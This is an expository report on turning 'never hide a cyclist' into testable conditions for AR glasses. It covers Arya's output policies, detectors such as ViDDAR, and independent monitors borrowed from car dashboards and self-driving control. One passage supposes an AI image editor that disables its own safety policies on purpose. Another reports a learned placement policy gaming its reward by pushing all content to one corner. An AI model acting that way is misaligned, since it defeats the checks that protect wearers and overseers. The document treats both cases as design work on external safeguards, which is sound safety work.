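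## Turning a protected fact into a condition that can be tested

Two testers could disagree about whether the pedestrian's glasses obey the rule "Never hide a cyclist." The route line might cover only the cyclist's wheels, the cyclist might vanish for a twentieth of a second, or the rider might be on an electric scooter.

*Security and Privacy Approaches in Mixed Reality* (2018) gives an example of such a rule from the Arya prototype: "Don't obscure pedestrians or road signs". *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience* (2025) states that existing safety tools still lacked a clear formal account of what makes virtual content harmful or misleading.

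Researchers on self-driving cars have the same problem. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical carmaker ordering an image classifier from a supplier. Someone has to decide whether the classifier must classify everything within range of the car's laser scanner or everything above a certain size in the picture. Otherwise, any behaviour is acceptable and there is nothing to test.

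### Matching the display to the street

Wang and colleagues, who fooled Vision Pro wearers with false blocks and flowerpots, also developed a notation that is a good place to start. O_r is the set of physical objects in the scene, and O_m is the set of objects the wearer sees through the headset. A grounding function, written π, maps each object in O_m to the physical object it stands for, or to ∅ if there is none. Every object also has a type, such as "cyclist", and attributes, such as colour.

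Suppose the street contains a cyclist, a bollard and a poster, and the glasses show the cyclist, the bollard and a route line. Then π maps the displayed cyclist to the real one and the route line to ∅. Nothing on the display maps to the poster, because the glasses have hidden it.

Wang and colleagues use this notation to define two kinds of attack, which they drew from 36 scenarios proposed by 12 researchers. An injection adds an object that maps to ∅. An overlay makes a real object look like a different type of thing, or gives it false attributes. Neither definition covers removal. A tester who checked only the displayed objects would never find a missing cyclist. The rule against removal below therefore extends their scheme by requiring the tester to also start from the street and look for each object's counterpart on the display.

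Let K be the protected types, such as cyclists, pedestrians and warning signs. Let P be the physical objects of those types that the wearer could see in the raw view. P is limited to visible objects because the glasses would otherwise have to show a cyclist hidden behind a lorry.

| Condition | In symbols | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing protected disappears | For every r in P, some m in O_m has π(m) = r | The glasses paint over the cyclist along with a poster |
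| Nothing protected is invented | For every m in O_m with type(m) in K, π(m) ≠ ∅ | A cyclist appears on an empty road |
| Type stays the same | For every m with π(m) ≠ ∅, if type(m) or type(π(m)) is in K, the two are equal | The cyclist looks like a pedestrian |
| Protected attributes stay the same | For every m with π(m) in P, each protected attribute of m matches that of π(m), within a stated tolerance | The cyclist appears five metres further away |

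The condition on type must apply to anything shown as a cyclist, as well as to real cyclists. Otherwise the glasses could make a bollard look like a cyclist without breaking the ban on invention, because there would be a real object behind the image. If the glasses show one cyclist twice, the copy must map to ∅, or it will count as real.

The protected attributes should be few. For a cyclist they could be position, direction and speed, but not jacket colour. For a sign they would include its meaning and any numbers.

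A displayed object's type is whatever the wearer takes it to be, and software can't determine that from its own records. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study still saw a fruit basket after confirming that the fruit was virtual. A tester therefore has to ask people what they see or, as a substitute, run a separate recogniser on the displayed image.

The set P causes a similar difficulty. In a staged test, the tester knows who is on the street, but in everyday use the software has only the list of people its recogniser detected. If P is that list, glasses that hide an undetected cyclist can still satisfy all four conditions. A maker that claims to meet the conditions should say whether P included everyone on the street or only the people detected.

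The same conditions apply to an AI summary, with statements in the source taking the place of physical objects. For example, if the source announces a product recall, the summary must include the recall and must not present it as an optional upgrade.

### From single frames to a whole crossing

The four conditions describe one instant, but some failures show up only over time. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give an example from KITTI, a public collection of driving footage. A recogniser labelled a cyclist correctly in two successive frames, then called the same person a pedestrian in the next, 0.04 seconds later. Each label might look reasonable by itself, but the change matters because software uses an object's type to predict where it will go.

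They connect this to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle struck a pedestrian whom several sensors had detected. In the terms used here, the pedestrian never disappeared from the system's data, but the type the software assigned kept changing, so it couldn't predict the person's path.

They suggest requiring the system to give a new object a type within one second and keep that type until the object disappears. They have also developed a formal language for such rules, which lets a program search recorded data for violations, sometimes without anyone first labelling what was really there. If the rule is too strict, they suggest accepting the right type in four frames out of five. That version must apply to every run of five frames, not just on average over a walk.

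### How visible is visible enough

A cyclist can meet all four conditions and still be nearly impossible to see through a bright glow or behind a thick line. The specification therefore needs limits on area, contrast, delay and duration. Rules for cars provide examples of how regulators write such limits.

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility* sets requirements for reversing cameras. A tester places seven objects behind the car. The screen must show the full width and height of five of them, and a strip at least 150 millimetres wide of each of the other two. Three of the objects must appear, on average, at least 5 minutes of arc (a twelfth of a degree) wide. The picture must appear within two seconds of the driver selecting reverse and stay until the driver changes the view or leaves reverse. The next time the driver reverses, the required view must come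 back, whatever view the driver chose before.

Some of these numbers would be far too lax for the pedestrian. At 18 metres, a cyclist half a metre wide spans about 95 minutes of arc, so the glasses could shrink the cyclist to about a twentieth of that width and still meet the size limit. In two seconds the cyclist would cover 10 of the 18 metres, leaving the pedestrian 1.6 seconds, barely more than the 1.5 seconds assumed earlier for noticing and stopping. A limit recorded by GlobalAutoRegs for devices that give drivers an indirect view is closer to what the pedestrian needs. It allows 200 milliseconds to scan and render the image and reset, in which time the cyclist moves one metre.

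Contrast needs its own limit because clear glasses can hide things without covering them. *UN Regulation No. 166*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), defines luminance contrast as the ratio of an object's brightness to that of its immediate surroundings. Suppose the cyclist's jacket has a brightness of 200 units and the wall behind it 100, a ratio of 2. If the glasses add a glow of 100 units in front of both, the ratio falls to 300 ÷ 200, or 1.5.

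The minimum contrast should be set relative to the raw view, because a fixed minimum wouldn't work on the street. A 2010 proposal from UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts talks on vehicle rules, used a fixed minimum for cameras in sunlight. It counted parts of the image as saturated if the contrast ratio of a test pattern fell below 2.0, and allowed them to fill at most 15% of the image. But that pattern was black and white, with a ratio of at least 20 to begin with. A cyclist in a grey coat at dusk might have a ratio of only 1.2 even without the glasses.

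A specification for the pedestrian's glasses might look like this:

| Quantity | Illustrative limit for an approaching cyclist |
|---|---|
| Area | At least 80% of the part visible in the raw view stays uncovered |
| Contrast | The difference in brightness from the background, as a percentage, stays at 80% or more of its raw value |
| Delay | The cyclist appears within 0.1 seconds of entering the raw view, and the image is never older than that |
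| Duration | The cyclist then stays visible, with no gap longer than 0.05 seconds and no more than one gap in any second |

The delay limit also rules out a frozen picture, which would show a cyclist clearly but in the wrong place. The gap limit is shorter than the 80-millisecond blanks that made changes in photographs hard to find, but that doesn't prove shorter gaps are harmless.

These numbers are invented, and a maker would need evidence for its own. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, describe a way to get that evidence. They used data from about 2,000 people who recognised cars in images altered by blur, artificial frost and six other changes. For each change, they estimated how far an image could deteriorate before people did worse. On their scale, 0 means no visible deterioration, and people did no worse with frost up to 0.84. They then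 required that a recogniser's accuracy not drop as images deteriorated within the same range.

Hu and colleagues used people to set a standard for machines, but the method could also set one for displays. Researchers would cover or dim cyclists by increasing amounts and find the point at which people started to miss them. The result would apply only to people who were looking for cyclists, not to someone absorbed in finding a hotel. The requirement also compares average accuracy, so software could get worse at detecting people in dark coats, get better at detecting people in bright ones, and still pass. A test for glasses should therefore report accuracy for the worst group of cases as well as the average.

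The conditions of a test limit what it can establish. Under Regulation No. 166, testers check camera systems in light of 7,000 to 10,000 lux and use dimmer light only if the manufacturer asks, so a system could pass and still be useless at dusk.

### Displayed, correct and noticed

A maker could guarantee that a protected fact is on the display, that its meaning is intact, or that the person takes it in. The limits in the table cover only the first guarantee, and a tester can check them by comparing the output with the raw view.

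Meaning is harder to measure. If the glasses turn "Give way to cyclists" into "Cyclists give way", the meaning is reversed even though every letter is sharp and nothing covers the sign. *ViDDAR* (2025), which describes a tool for finding virtual content that interferes with a task, treats obstruction and manipulation of information as separate problems, and notes that methods based on visual features can't detect whether content misleads people about what an object is for. A maker can still test meaning, but the result will probably be an error rate, such as one mistranslated warning in 10,000.

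Nobody can guarantee that a particular pedestrian will notice a particular cyclist. Regulation No. 166 has "the driver's awareness of vulnerable road users" in its title, but its vision test checks whether the driver could see a cylinder one metre high and 30 centimetres wide from a defined eye position.

Experiments can measure how often people notice, but they need to be large. To show with 95% confidence that wearers miss fewer than 1% of cyclists, a maker would need about 300 trials with no misses, because wearers who missed 1% would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Each person can be surprised only once, so the maker would need about 300 people. Pedestrians without glasses also miss some cyclists, so a fairer requirement is that wearers miss no more than pedestrians without glasses do. If misses are rare, showing that would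 take even more people.

### Why the rule can't be "lose no information"

A maker might prefer to promise that its glasses lose no information, rather than use lists and thresholds. Statisticians can define that promise precisely. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition from earlier work, under which signal A is more informative than signal B if people can do at least as well with A as with B, whatever decision they face and whatever is at stake.

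Nobody can check every possible decision, but Blackwell found a simpler test. Signal A is at least as informative as signal B if someone who has A, but doesn't know the truth, can produce B by adding noise to A. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) describes this noise, or garbling, as containing no additional information about the state of the world. In 1951 Blackwell proved that the two definitions of "at least as informative" agree when there are only two possible states, such as "cyclist" and "no cyclist". By 1953 he and others had extended the result to more general cases.

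If glasses hide one cyclist in ten at random, someone with the raw view could reproduce the filtered view by erasing each cyclist with a one-in-ten chance. Someone with only the filtered view couldn't recover the raw one, because an empty picture doesn't show whether a cyclist was erased. The filtered view is therefore less informative. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ordering by informativeness to define when an AI assistant interferes with what a person observes.

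But hiding a poster also fails this test, because you can delete the poster from the raw view but can't recover it from the blank wall left behind. Any filter that makes two different streets look the same loses information, so a strict rule against losing information would forbid every useful filter.

The rule would also allow some dangerous changes. Glasses that swapped left and right would lose no information, since swapping the image back would recover the raw view, but the pedestrian would see the cyclist coming from the wrong side. Putting forty labels in empty parts of the view would also lose no information. The rule would allow both changes because Blackwell's ordering assumes a person who uses every detail perfectly, which real pedestrians don't do.

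The information test works better when it covers only the protected facts. The displayed view must then reveal as much as the raw view about the cyclist's presence, position and speed. Hiding a poster usually passes, because the poster gives no clue about cyclists. But if the poster were behind glass that reflected a cyclist coming round the corner, hiding it would fail the information test. The four conditions would still allow it, since the cyclist isn't directly in view. To apply the information test, however, a tester would need to know everything in the scene that gave a clue about cyclists.

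*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when a fact is either true or false, comparing how informative two sources are comes down to two kinds of error, which here are missed cyclists and false ones. Suppose one pair of glasses misses 1% of cyclists and shows a false one in 5% of empty scenes, while another misses 5% and shows a false one in 1%. Neither pair is more informative. A pedestrian might prefer the pair with fewer misses, while a driver who brakes hard at every false cyclist might prefer the pair with fewer false ones. This is a good reason to set separate limits for removal and invention instead of combining them into one accuracy score.

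### What an empty view is worth

The effect of hiding one cyclist in ten depends on how common cyclists are. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a cyclist is approaching when the pedestrian looks left. To keep the sums simple, suppose too that the raw view would always show the cyclist and that the pedestrian would always notice. Out of 100,000 looks:

- 99,000 have no cyclist, so the view is empty
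- 900 have a cyclist whom the glasses show
- 100 have a cyclist whom the glasses hide, so the view is also empty.

The view is empty 99,100 times, and a cyclist is coming in 100 of those cases. When the pedestrian sees an empty street, the chance that a cyclist is coming is 100 ÷ 99,100, or about 0.1%. With the raw view, it would be zero.

The filtered view is still useful, since it reduces the chance of a cyclist from 1% to 0.1%. But someone who crosses ten roads a day would meet a hidden cyclist about once every 100 days. A careful pedestrian who knew this would still have to lift the glasses and check before every crossing, even when the filtered view showed no cyclist.

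The pedestrian can be careful in this way only if they know how the filter behaves. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows an assistant's policy, and how the situation works, can form accurate probabilities even when the assistant interferes with what they see. A pedestrian who wrongly believes the glasses never hide cyclists will put the chance of a hidden cyclist at zero.

Publishing an average rate wouldn't fully solve this. Suppose one cyclist in ten passes in front of a poster, and the glasses hide all of those cyclists and no others. The overall rate is the same, but an empty view in front of a poster is worthless, because the chance of a cyclist there is still 1%, while an empty view elsewhere is completely reliable. Test results should therefore give separate rates for different backgrounds, lighting and types of rider.

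### Vague categories

It can be unclear whether someone pushing a bicycle, a child on a scooter or a delivery robot counts as a cyclist. The rule against hiding can avoid most of these disputes by using a broad category, such as "anything moving that could reach the wearer within five seconds". This category also sets a range, which is 25 metres for our cyclist and about 70 metres for a car at 50 kilometres an hour. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian would then no longer violate the condition on type, but showing the wrong speed would still violate the condition on attributes.

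Regulation No. 166 uses a cylinder as its test object, so it doesn't have to define who counts as a vulnerable road user. This works for mirrors, which reflect cylinders and children equally well. But a recogniser might detect one and miss the other, so glasses that rely on one must be tested with real people or realistic dummies.

Recognisers' classifications are often uncertain as well. In Hekmatnejad and colleagues' KITTI example, the recogniser assigned its classification of one cyclist only a 57% probability of being correct. The rule against hiding should apply even when the software estimates that an object is probably not a cyclist, perhaps whenever it puts the chance above 5%, because a mistake would only leave a poster visible. Adding a mark should require more certainty.

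### Context and conflicts

Different settings need different lists of protected facts. *Real-Time Visual Obstruction Detection in Surgical Augmented Reality* (2026) describes a system that checks whether virtual content covers a surgeon's instruments, which would not appear on a list for pedestrians. On the street, an object's importance also changes from moment to moment. In *What to Distinguish and How?* (2026), people with low vision tried a prototype that highlighted objects around them. They suggested that it distinguish moving objects by how likely a collision was. The likelihood of a collision is easier to test than "importance" because a tester can calculate it from position and speed.

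In the same study, the prototype highlighted large outdoor surfaces such as pavements, and this interfered with the highlights on objects that stood on them. One participant suggested reserving a colour for surfaces people can walk on.

Conditions that only forbid changes can't conflict in this way. Apart from the camera's own limits, a pass-through headset satisfies them all by showing current, unaltered camera video. Conflicts start when a specification also requires the system to add something, such as a collision mark, a sign that something is missing or a stop control. For example, a mark on the cyclist might cover a warning sign.

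The specification should therefore define which addition must move or wait. Two workable rules are that no addition may cover a protected object and that, when two additions need the same space, the one about the more immediate harm stays. The collision mark would then move to the cyclist's other side, away from the warning sign, and the notice about a hidden poster would wait until the cyclist had passed.

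## Enforcing the conditions between the software and the display

A rule about cyclists has an effect only if software applies it to each image before the wearer sees it. On a display that refreshes 60 times a second, the software has about 17 milliseconds to find the cyclist, compare their position with everything the apps are about to draw, and change whatever breaks the rule. An output policy is a rule enforced at this point, between the software and the display.

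*Securing Augmented Reality Output* (Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues, 2017) describes Arya, the first prototype to enforce output policies. At the time, Microsoft advised developers for its HoloLens headset not to cover too much of the wearer's view, but the headset didn't enforce this advice. The headset avoided conflicts between immersive apps by running only one at a time. Lebeck and colleagues wanted several apps to share the view safely, even if some were buggy or malicious.

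### Recognisers, virtual objects and policies

In Arya, recognisers process the camera data and give each app only what it needs, such as the position of flat surfaces. Other researchers had proposed this in 2013 to protect privacy, since a game that needs a tabletop doesn't need video of the whole room. Lebeck and colleagues found that the platform can also use recognisers to locate people and check whether an app is covering one.

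To display something, an app sends Arya a request to create a virtual object, such as a route arrow, with a size, position and opacity. Arya can then make one arrow transparent without changing the rest of the route, whereas on an ordinary computer the app controls everything inside its window.

Each policy consists of a condition and an action. Lebeck and colleagues drew many of their conditions from existing guidelines, including a city's advice on trees that block road signs. These guidelines covered what to avoid but not what software should do about a violation, so the researchers had to add the actions. Six of their ten policies show the range:

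| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| An object covers a pedestrian or road sign | Make it fully transparent |
| An object covers an exit sign | Make it fully transparent |
| The car is moving | Make text messages and social media fully transparent |
| An advertisement extends beyond a real billboard | Make it fully transparent |
| An object covers another app's object | Make it fully transparent |
| An object moves faster than a set speed | Slow it to that speed |

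Policy writers must choose from a fixed set of conditions and actions. If they could write arbitrary code, a bad policy could freeze the display or alter the view as dangerously as a bad app.

Only three of the ten policies require Arya to recognise something in the real world. One covers pedestrians and road signs, another exit signs, and the third billboards. The other seven use facts the platform already has, such as the speed of a virtual object, so recognition errors don't affect them.

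The billboard policy also copes better with missed detections. If the recogniser misses a pedestrian, an app can cover that pedestrian, but if it misses a billboard, an advertisement does not appear. Allowing content only in places known to be safe is therefore more cautious than forbidding it in known dangerous ones. The billboard policy would still fail if the recogniser mistook the side of a van for a billboard.

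### What happens in every frame

Arya can apply some policies when an app makes a request. For example, it can refuse to create an object that would stay fixed in the middle of the wearer's view. But a cyclist can ride behind a label that hasn't moved, without any app requesting anything. In every frame, Arya therefore:

1. updates its record of the real scene
2. checks each virtual object against the policies and sets limits, such as a maximum opacity
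3. processes new requests from apps within those limits
4. tells apps if the limits on their objects have changed
5. draws the frame.

The limits stay in force while Arya processes new requests. Otherwise an app could make its label opaque again just after the check in every frame. Arya tells an app that a limit has changed but not why, because the reason could reveal that someone is standing in front of the wearer.

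Lebeck and colleagues suggest that checking every 100 milliseconds might be enough. That is probably too slow for the pedestrian's glasses, because a label could then hide the cyclist for twice as long as the 50-millisecond gap in the previous section's example specification.

### Why actions can only make content less intrusive

Suppose one policy moves a label off a pedestrian and onto a road sign, and another moves it off the sign and back onto the pedestrian. The label could jump back and forth indefinitely. Arya avoids this by allowing only actions that make content less intrusive. A policy can make a virtual object smaller, slower or more transparent, or remove it, but can't move it.

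This restriction lets policies combine without conflict. If one policy sets a label's opacity to 50% and another sets it to 30%, the label can't obey both. Arya instead treats each number as a maximum and applies the lower one:

permitted opacity = min(50%, 30%) = 30%

A label at 30% satisfies both policies, whatever order Arya checks them in. A third policy with a maximum of 60% would change nothing.

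The restriction also makes Arya fail-safe, meaning that a fault leaves the system in a safe state. A faulty or malicious policy could remove every label but couldn't add anything to the view, so at worst the wearer would see the street unaltered.

However, an empty display isn't always safe. If a collision warning overlapped a restaurant review, the policy against covering other apps' objects could make the warning transparent. Lebeck and colleagues suggest giving some apps priority over others, but leave this to future work. Arya's approach works better for rules against hiding things than for rules that require the system to show something.

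Arya also limits each object separately, so under a policy that only reduces opacity, overlapping objects could still obscure what is behind them. On a pass-through headset, a label at 30% opacity leaves 70% of the scene's brightness. Five such labels stacked together would leave 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Arya's pedestrian policy avoids this by making the covering object fully transparent, but a policy that only reduces opacity should limit the combined opacity of overlapping objects.

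Even one label at 30% opacity could reduce contrast too much. In the earlier example, a cyclist with a brightness of 200 units is seen against a wall of 100. A pale label of 150 in front of both would change the cyclist to 185 and the wall to 115. The cyclist would then be only 61% brighter than the wall instead of 100%, which is below the 80% minimum in the example specification. The label would need an opacity of about 14% or less to meet that minimum.

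### Tests in a simulated world

Lebeck and colleagues tested Arya in home, driving and office scenes that they built with a game engine. For each scene, they wrote two apps that deliberately misbehaved. In the driving scene, one app put advertisements on blank billboards but also scattered them across the rest of the view. With the policies on, the advertisements stayed on the billboards and no longer covered pedestrians. Nine of the ten policies worked in these scenes. The researchers couldn't test the tenth, which disables input to transparent objects, because the prototype had no meaningful user input.

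They measured speed in a separate scene with 500 virtual objects, all of which moved and broke the active policy in every frame.

| Active policy | Frames per second | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 19.5 ms |
| Don't cover pedestrians or road signs | 49.0 | 20.4 ms |
| Don't cover exit signs | 43.7 | 22.9 ms |
| Don't cover other apps' objects | 32.3 | 31.0 ms |

The pedestrian policy added about a millisecond per frame, while the slowest policy added more than 11. That policy has to compare virtual objects with one another, and an early version ran at under two frames per second because it repeated the same calculations. With a more realistic load of 48 objects and seven active policies, enforcement barely affected speed.

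These results suggest that the rules can be applied quickly enough. But they leave out the time a real recogniser would need, because Arya's prototype didn't have one. Lebeck and colleagues labelled the people, signs and billboards in their scenes in advance, so recognition was always correct.

### How misses accumulate

A real recogniser misses some people. Its recall is the share of cyclists it detects. If recall is 99% per encounter and encounters are independent, the chance of detecting all of 100 cyclists is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of missing at least one is about 63%.

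| Recall | At least one miss in 100 encounters | In 1,000 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 99.9% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If the detector misses a cyclist, the display hides them only if an app's content would cover them. At 99% recall, the chance of hiding at least one cyclist in 100 encounters is 63% if content would cover every cyclist, but about 2% if it would cover one in 50. Reducing that to one in 500 would help as much as raising recall from 99% to 99.9%, and may well be easier, since it could be done by showing less while the wearer is walking.

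Real encounters aren't independent, though. If a recogniser often misses people in dark coats at dusk, a user who walks home at that hour may experience several misses a week, while one who walks at midday may never experience any. Lebeck and colleagues suggest that recognisers could output confidence estimates, which the platform could combine over several frames. This would help when a detection flickers on and off, but not when the recogniser misses the person in every frame.

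Arya's policies also control only when and where an object appears, not its content, so they allow a virtual spider wherever they allow a virtual cat. A false wet-floor sign on clear pavement, or a wrong translation beside a road sign, could satisfy all ten policies.

Roesner and Kohno wrote in 2021 that commercial platforms had largely not addressed the safety problems their group had identified. Researchers have continued to work on detection. *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience* describes a system that uses a vision-language model (an AI model that processes images and text) to find blocked objects. In one example, a virtual arrow covers a stop sign until the software makes the arrow translucent.

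### Learning where to put things

Making a label transparent protects the view but loses the label. Ahn, Gorlatova and colleagues, in *Adaptive Fog-Based Output Security for Augmented Reality*, tried moving objects instead in 2018. They argued that nobody could write rules for every possible scene, so they used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a high score. In simplified form, the score for each object was:

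2 × (distance to the side of, above or below real objects) − 1 × (distance in front of them) − 1.5 × (distance moved from its original position)

This score is a trade-off, like the one in which eleven posters outweighed a cyclist, so it does not rule out covering a sign. It also has no distance at which an object counts as far enough away. With one real sign, moving a label another metre to the side adds 2 points and subtracts 1.5, so moving it further always raises the score. Ahn and colleagues kept a hand-written rule alongside the learned policy. The rule made virtual objects transparent when they came too close to the user or to something real.

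In a simulation with a large sign and virtual objects flying around at random, those objects covered 34% of the display on average. The transparency rule alone reduced this to 21%, and adding the learned policy reduced it to 7%. Nine people who compared pairs of still images all preferred the learned layouts to Arya's.

However, the 7% figure measures how much of the display is covered, regardless of what is behind the objects. A system could score 7% while covering the whole sign, or 0% by hiding all its own content. The learned policy received the exact position and size of everything in the scene, so these tests also assumed perfect recognition.

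In *Adaptive AR Visual Output Security using Reinforcement Learning Trained Policies*, DeChicchis, Ahn and Gorlatova (2019) moved the idea to a real headset, the Magic Leap One. When they rewarded the software for moving objects off something important, it learned to send everything to the top right of the view. They then penalised it for moving objects too far. The version that worked best moved objects gradually and received a larger reward for clearing the view quickly.

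DeChicchis and colleagues also constrained the learned policy with two hand-written rules. The policy acted only when an object's original position covered an important item, and the object returned to that position as soon as it was clear. The headset ran without noticeable slowdown, but the important item was a printed picture, which had to be detailed enough for the headset to track.

Both projects still needed fixed rules to constrain the learned policy. In the pedestrian's glasses, a learned policy could choose where to put a label, while a fixed rule kept the label transparent as long as it covered the cyclist.

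### When the AI is the platform

Arya's design assumes that its operating system, drivers and hardware can be trusted, but apps cannot. Arya can control what apps display because they must ask the platform to draw separate objects. An AI model could instead turn the camera video into the finished view, with signs translated and posters removed. The cyclist, the pavement and the labels would then be part of one image, so there would be no separate objects to make transparent.

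The model that edits the image might also identify the objects in it. If it misclassified the cyclist as part of a poster, it would paint over both. A check that relied on the same model would miss the cyclist too and approve the image. An AI that could edit the policies or decide when they ran could also disable them, by mistake or on purpose.

The check must therefore run outside the AI, in a component that the AI can't change. That component needs its own copy of the camera images and final control over what reaches the display. It also needs a safe fallback, such as live video.

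A separate recogniser would help to the extent that its mistakes differed from the AI's. If the AI hid 1% of cyclists and the recogniser independently missed 1%, only one cyclist in 10,000 would disappear unnoticed. But if developers trained both on similar footage, both might miss the same cyclist in a dark coat, and in the worst case the recogniser would catch none of the cyclists the AI hid.

Some checks don't require the checker to recognize what is in the image. The AI could declare which parts of the image it had changed, and the checker could compare the rest with the camera video, after allowing for fixed lens corrections. This would stop the AI from making undeclared changes, but it wouldn't show that the declared ones were harmless.

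### How cars check their warning lights

Carmakers already use independent checks for dashboard screens, where a software fault could hide a brake warning. *Digital Cluster and Safety Concept on AM62x* (Bhargav, Muralidharan and Pande) describes such checks on a Texas Instruments chip. The main processor draws the dials, and a separate processor draws the warning lights. The display hardware calculates a number, called a signature, from the pixels in the area around a light, and the system compares it with the signature of the correct image. A third processor, behind a hardware firewall, supervises the comparison, so a crash in the main software shouldn't disable it. The hardware can also report a possible freeze if the picture stops changing.

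Designers of such systems typically aim for fewer than 100 dangerous hardware failures per billion hours. ELISA (2022), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, also puts a watchdog outside Linux in its warning-light example.

Signatures work only when the correct image is known exactly. According to *Learning-Based Error Detection System for Advanced Vehicle Instrument Cluster Rendering* (Bürkle, Oboril and Scholl, 2024), blending a light into a moving map can change the light's signature even when a driver could still read it. The paper proposes a monitor that learns from thousands of correct images instead. It extracts visual features from the displayed light, compresses them using patterns common to correct lights, and reconstructs them. The features of a correct light stay almost the same, but those of a damaged one don't, so a large difference between the original and reconstructed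 features indicates an error.

The monitor raised no false alarms in tests. It missed 1,420 damaged images, but Bürkle and colleagues judged the damage too slight to affect a driver's understanding. They don't report testing that judgment with drivers.

They also searched for damaged images that could fool the monitor. They found none in 10,000 rounds when the monitor used all the features together, but found one in fewer than 100 rounds when an image had to pass on only a single feature. A failed search is weaker evidence of safety than a proof, and they acknowledge that exact checks are easier to prove safe.

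Bürkle and colleagues suggest redrawing the warning on a plain background if the monitor detects an error, because an exact check is possible there. The pedestrian's glasses could similarly reserve a small plain area for the stop control and the sign that something is missing. Trefz (2026), a product manager at the automotive software company Elektrobit, objects that checking warning lights after drawing them has kept their designs simple, and proposes using Linux to draw them safely in the first place. But simple designs seem acceptable for a few vital symbols.

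A fallback also needs testing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V185* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Volkswagen's recall of 75,323 cars whose dashboards could fail to show the speed, gear and warning lights at start-up. When the software found corrupt settings, it replaced them with default values that Volkswagen hadn't designed the dashboard to work with. The company first treated the fault as a quality problem because it believed affected cars wouldn't start, but a year later it found that in rare cases they could.

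Checks can also raise false alarms. Stellantis (2025) told technicians about an erroneous start-up message, "Warning Light Illumination Unavailable Service Required", that had no known effect on how the car worked. Drivers may learn to ignore such messages, as some ships' crews did with alarms.

### Checking an empty street

A car can check a brake warning because it knows what the warning should look like, but nobody can store a correct image of a street in advance. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) address a similar problem in self-driving cars. They want a safety monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary, and reliably prevents collisions. A monitor that interprets the scene itself can hardly meet all three requirements, because even telling snowflakes from obstacles takes complicated software.

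Their solution is to make the main software prove its case. Before the car continues, its controller must submit laser-scanner readings as evidence that the road is clear. The scanner signs each reading cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to submit but can't invent any. The monitor then checks that:

- every reading is at least the car's stopping distance away
- the readings extend to the edges of the lane
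- no gap between readings is larger than a set size.

If the controller leaves out readings from an obstacle, it creates a gap. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti when the road was clear. When they made the controller wrongly ignore the cables, the monitor stopped the car. The monitor had only 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved that the monitor's code was correct.

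The same idea could apply to the pedestrian's glasses. Before painting over a poster, the AI would have to submit depth readings showing an unbroken wall. A cyclist in front of the poster would produce closer readings, and leaving those out would create a gap. In either case, the checker could refuse the change without having to recognize the cyclist.

This check couldn't distinguish a cyclist from a drifting paper bag, but that matters less for glasses than for cars. Braking for a bag on a motorway could cause a crash, whereas briefly leaving a poster visible does no harm. The glasses would, however, need a depth sensor that could reach the far side of the street, and the check would still depend on that sensor being accurate. The sensor could miss thin objects that fall between its readings. The method only shows that a space is clear, so it couldn't detect a mistranslated sign.

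## Detecting changes of meaning

Suppose an overlay draws a small backwards 3 on top of the 3 on a road sign. Together the two shapes look like an 8, so a driver looking for exit 3 may drive past it. The overlay covers only part of one digit, so a limit like the one suggested earlier for cyclists, which lets overlays cover up to 20% of the visible area, would probably allow it. A ban on covering any part of a sign would prevent this, but it would also stop the glasses from printing a translation over the original words.

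Virtual content can change the meaning of what someone sees without covering any of it. A hospital sign may show that the emergency room is to the right while a virtual arrow next to it points left. The whole sign remains visible, so Arya's rules would allow the arrow. To catch it, software has to read the sign, interpret the arrow and detect the contradiction. Software also has to understand a sign to check that its protected attributes haven't changed.

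Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) give both examples in *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*. Gorlatova's group at Duke University has built two detectors, ViDDAR and VIM-Sense. Both compare the raw camera image with the augmented image, which shows the same scene with virtual content added.

### ViDDAR: finding the object that matters

ViDDAR checks for covered objects in four steps:

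1. A vision-language model looks at the raw image and names the one object that most needs attention, such as a stop sign.
2. Two other models find that object and trace its outline.
3. The software compares the raw and augmented images to find the virtual content.
4. If the virtual content covers at least 25% of the object, the software makes the content more transparent.

Arya needs a list of important objects in advance, but ViDDAR can infer from the scene which objects are important. For example, a stop sign is important beside a road, but not when it is for sale in a shop.

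The researchers tested this on 306 pairs of images with randomly placed virtual shapes. They labelled the pairs themselves, then asked 20 people to review ten pairs each, and most agreed with the labels. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the vision-language model, *ViDDAR* reports 92% accuracy. This rose only to 93% when the researchers gave the software the correct object, so naming the object was not the main source of error. When they used GPT-4o alone to judge whether virtual content covered the object, accuracy fell to 81%. Two older methods, which look for edges or eye-catching areas, scored 52%, little better than guessing.

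Asking the model to name every important object instead of just one reduced accuracy to 89%, because the software then raised alarms about minor objects. The 92% figure may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the 25% threshold after studying the same images.

On a phone, ViDDAR responded to a covered object in 0.53 seconds. That time excludes an earlier step in which the vision-language model names the object. This step usually takes more than six seconds, and the prototype performs it only when the user asks. If the pedestrian's glasses made their list of objects before the cyclist arrived, the cyclist might not be on it.

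A separate part of ViDDAR looks for changes of meaning. It asks GPT-4o whether the virtual content lines up with a real object, whether it looks realistic, and whether it would mislead someone about what the object is or does. ViDDAR raises an alarm only if all three answers are yes. In one test image, a virtual plant sits on a smart speaker, and someone might mistake the speaker for a flowerpot and water it.

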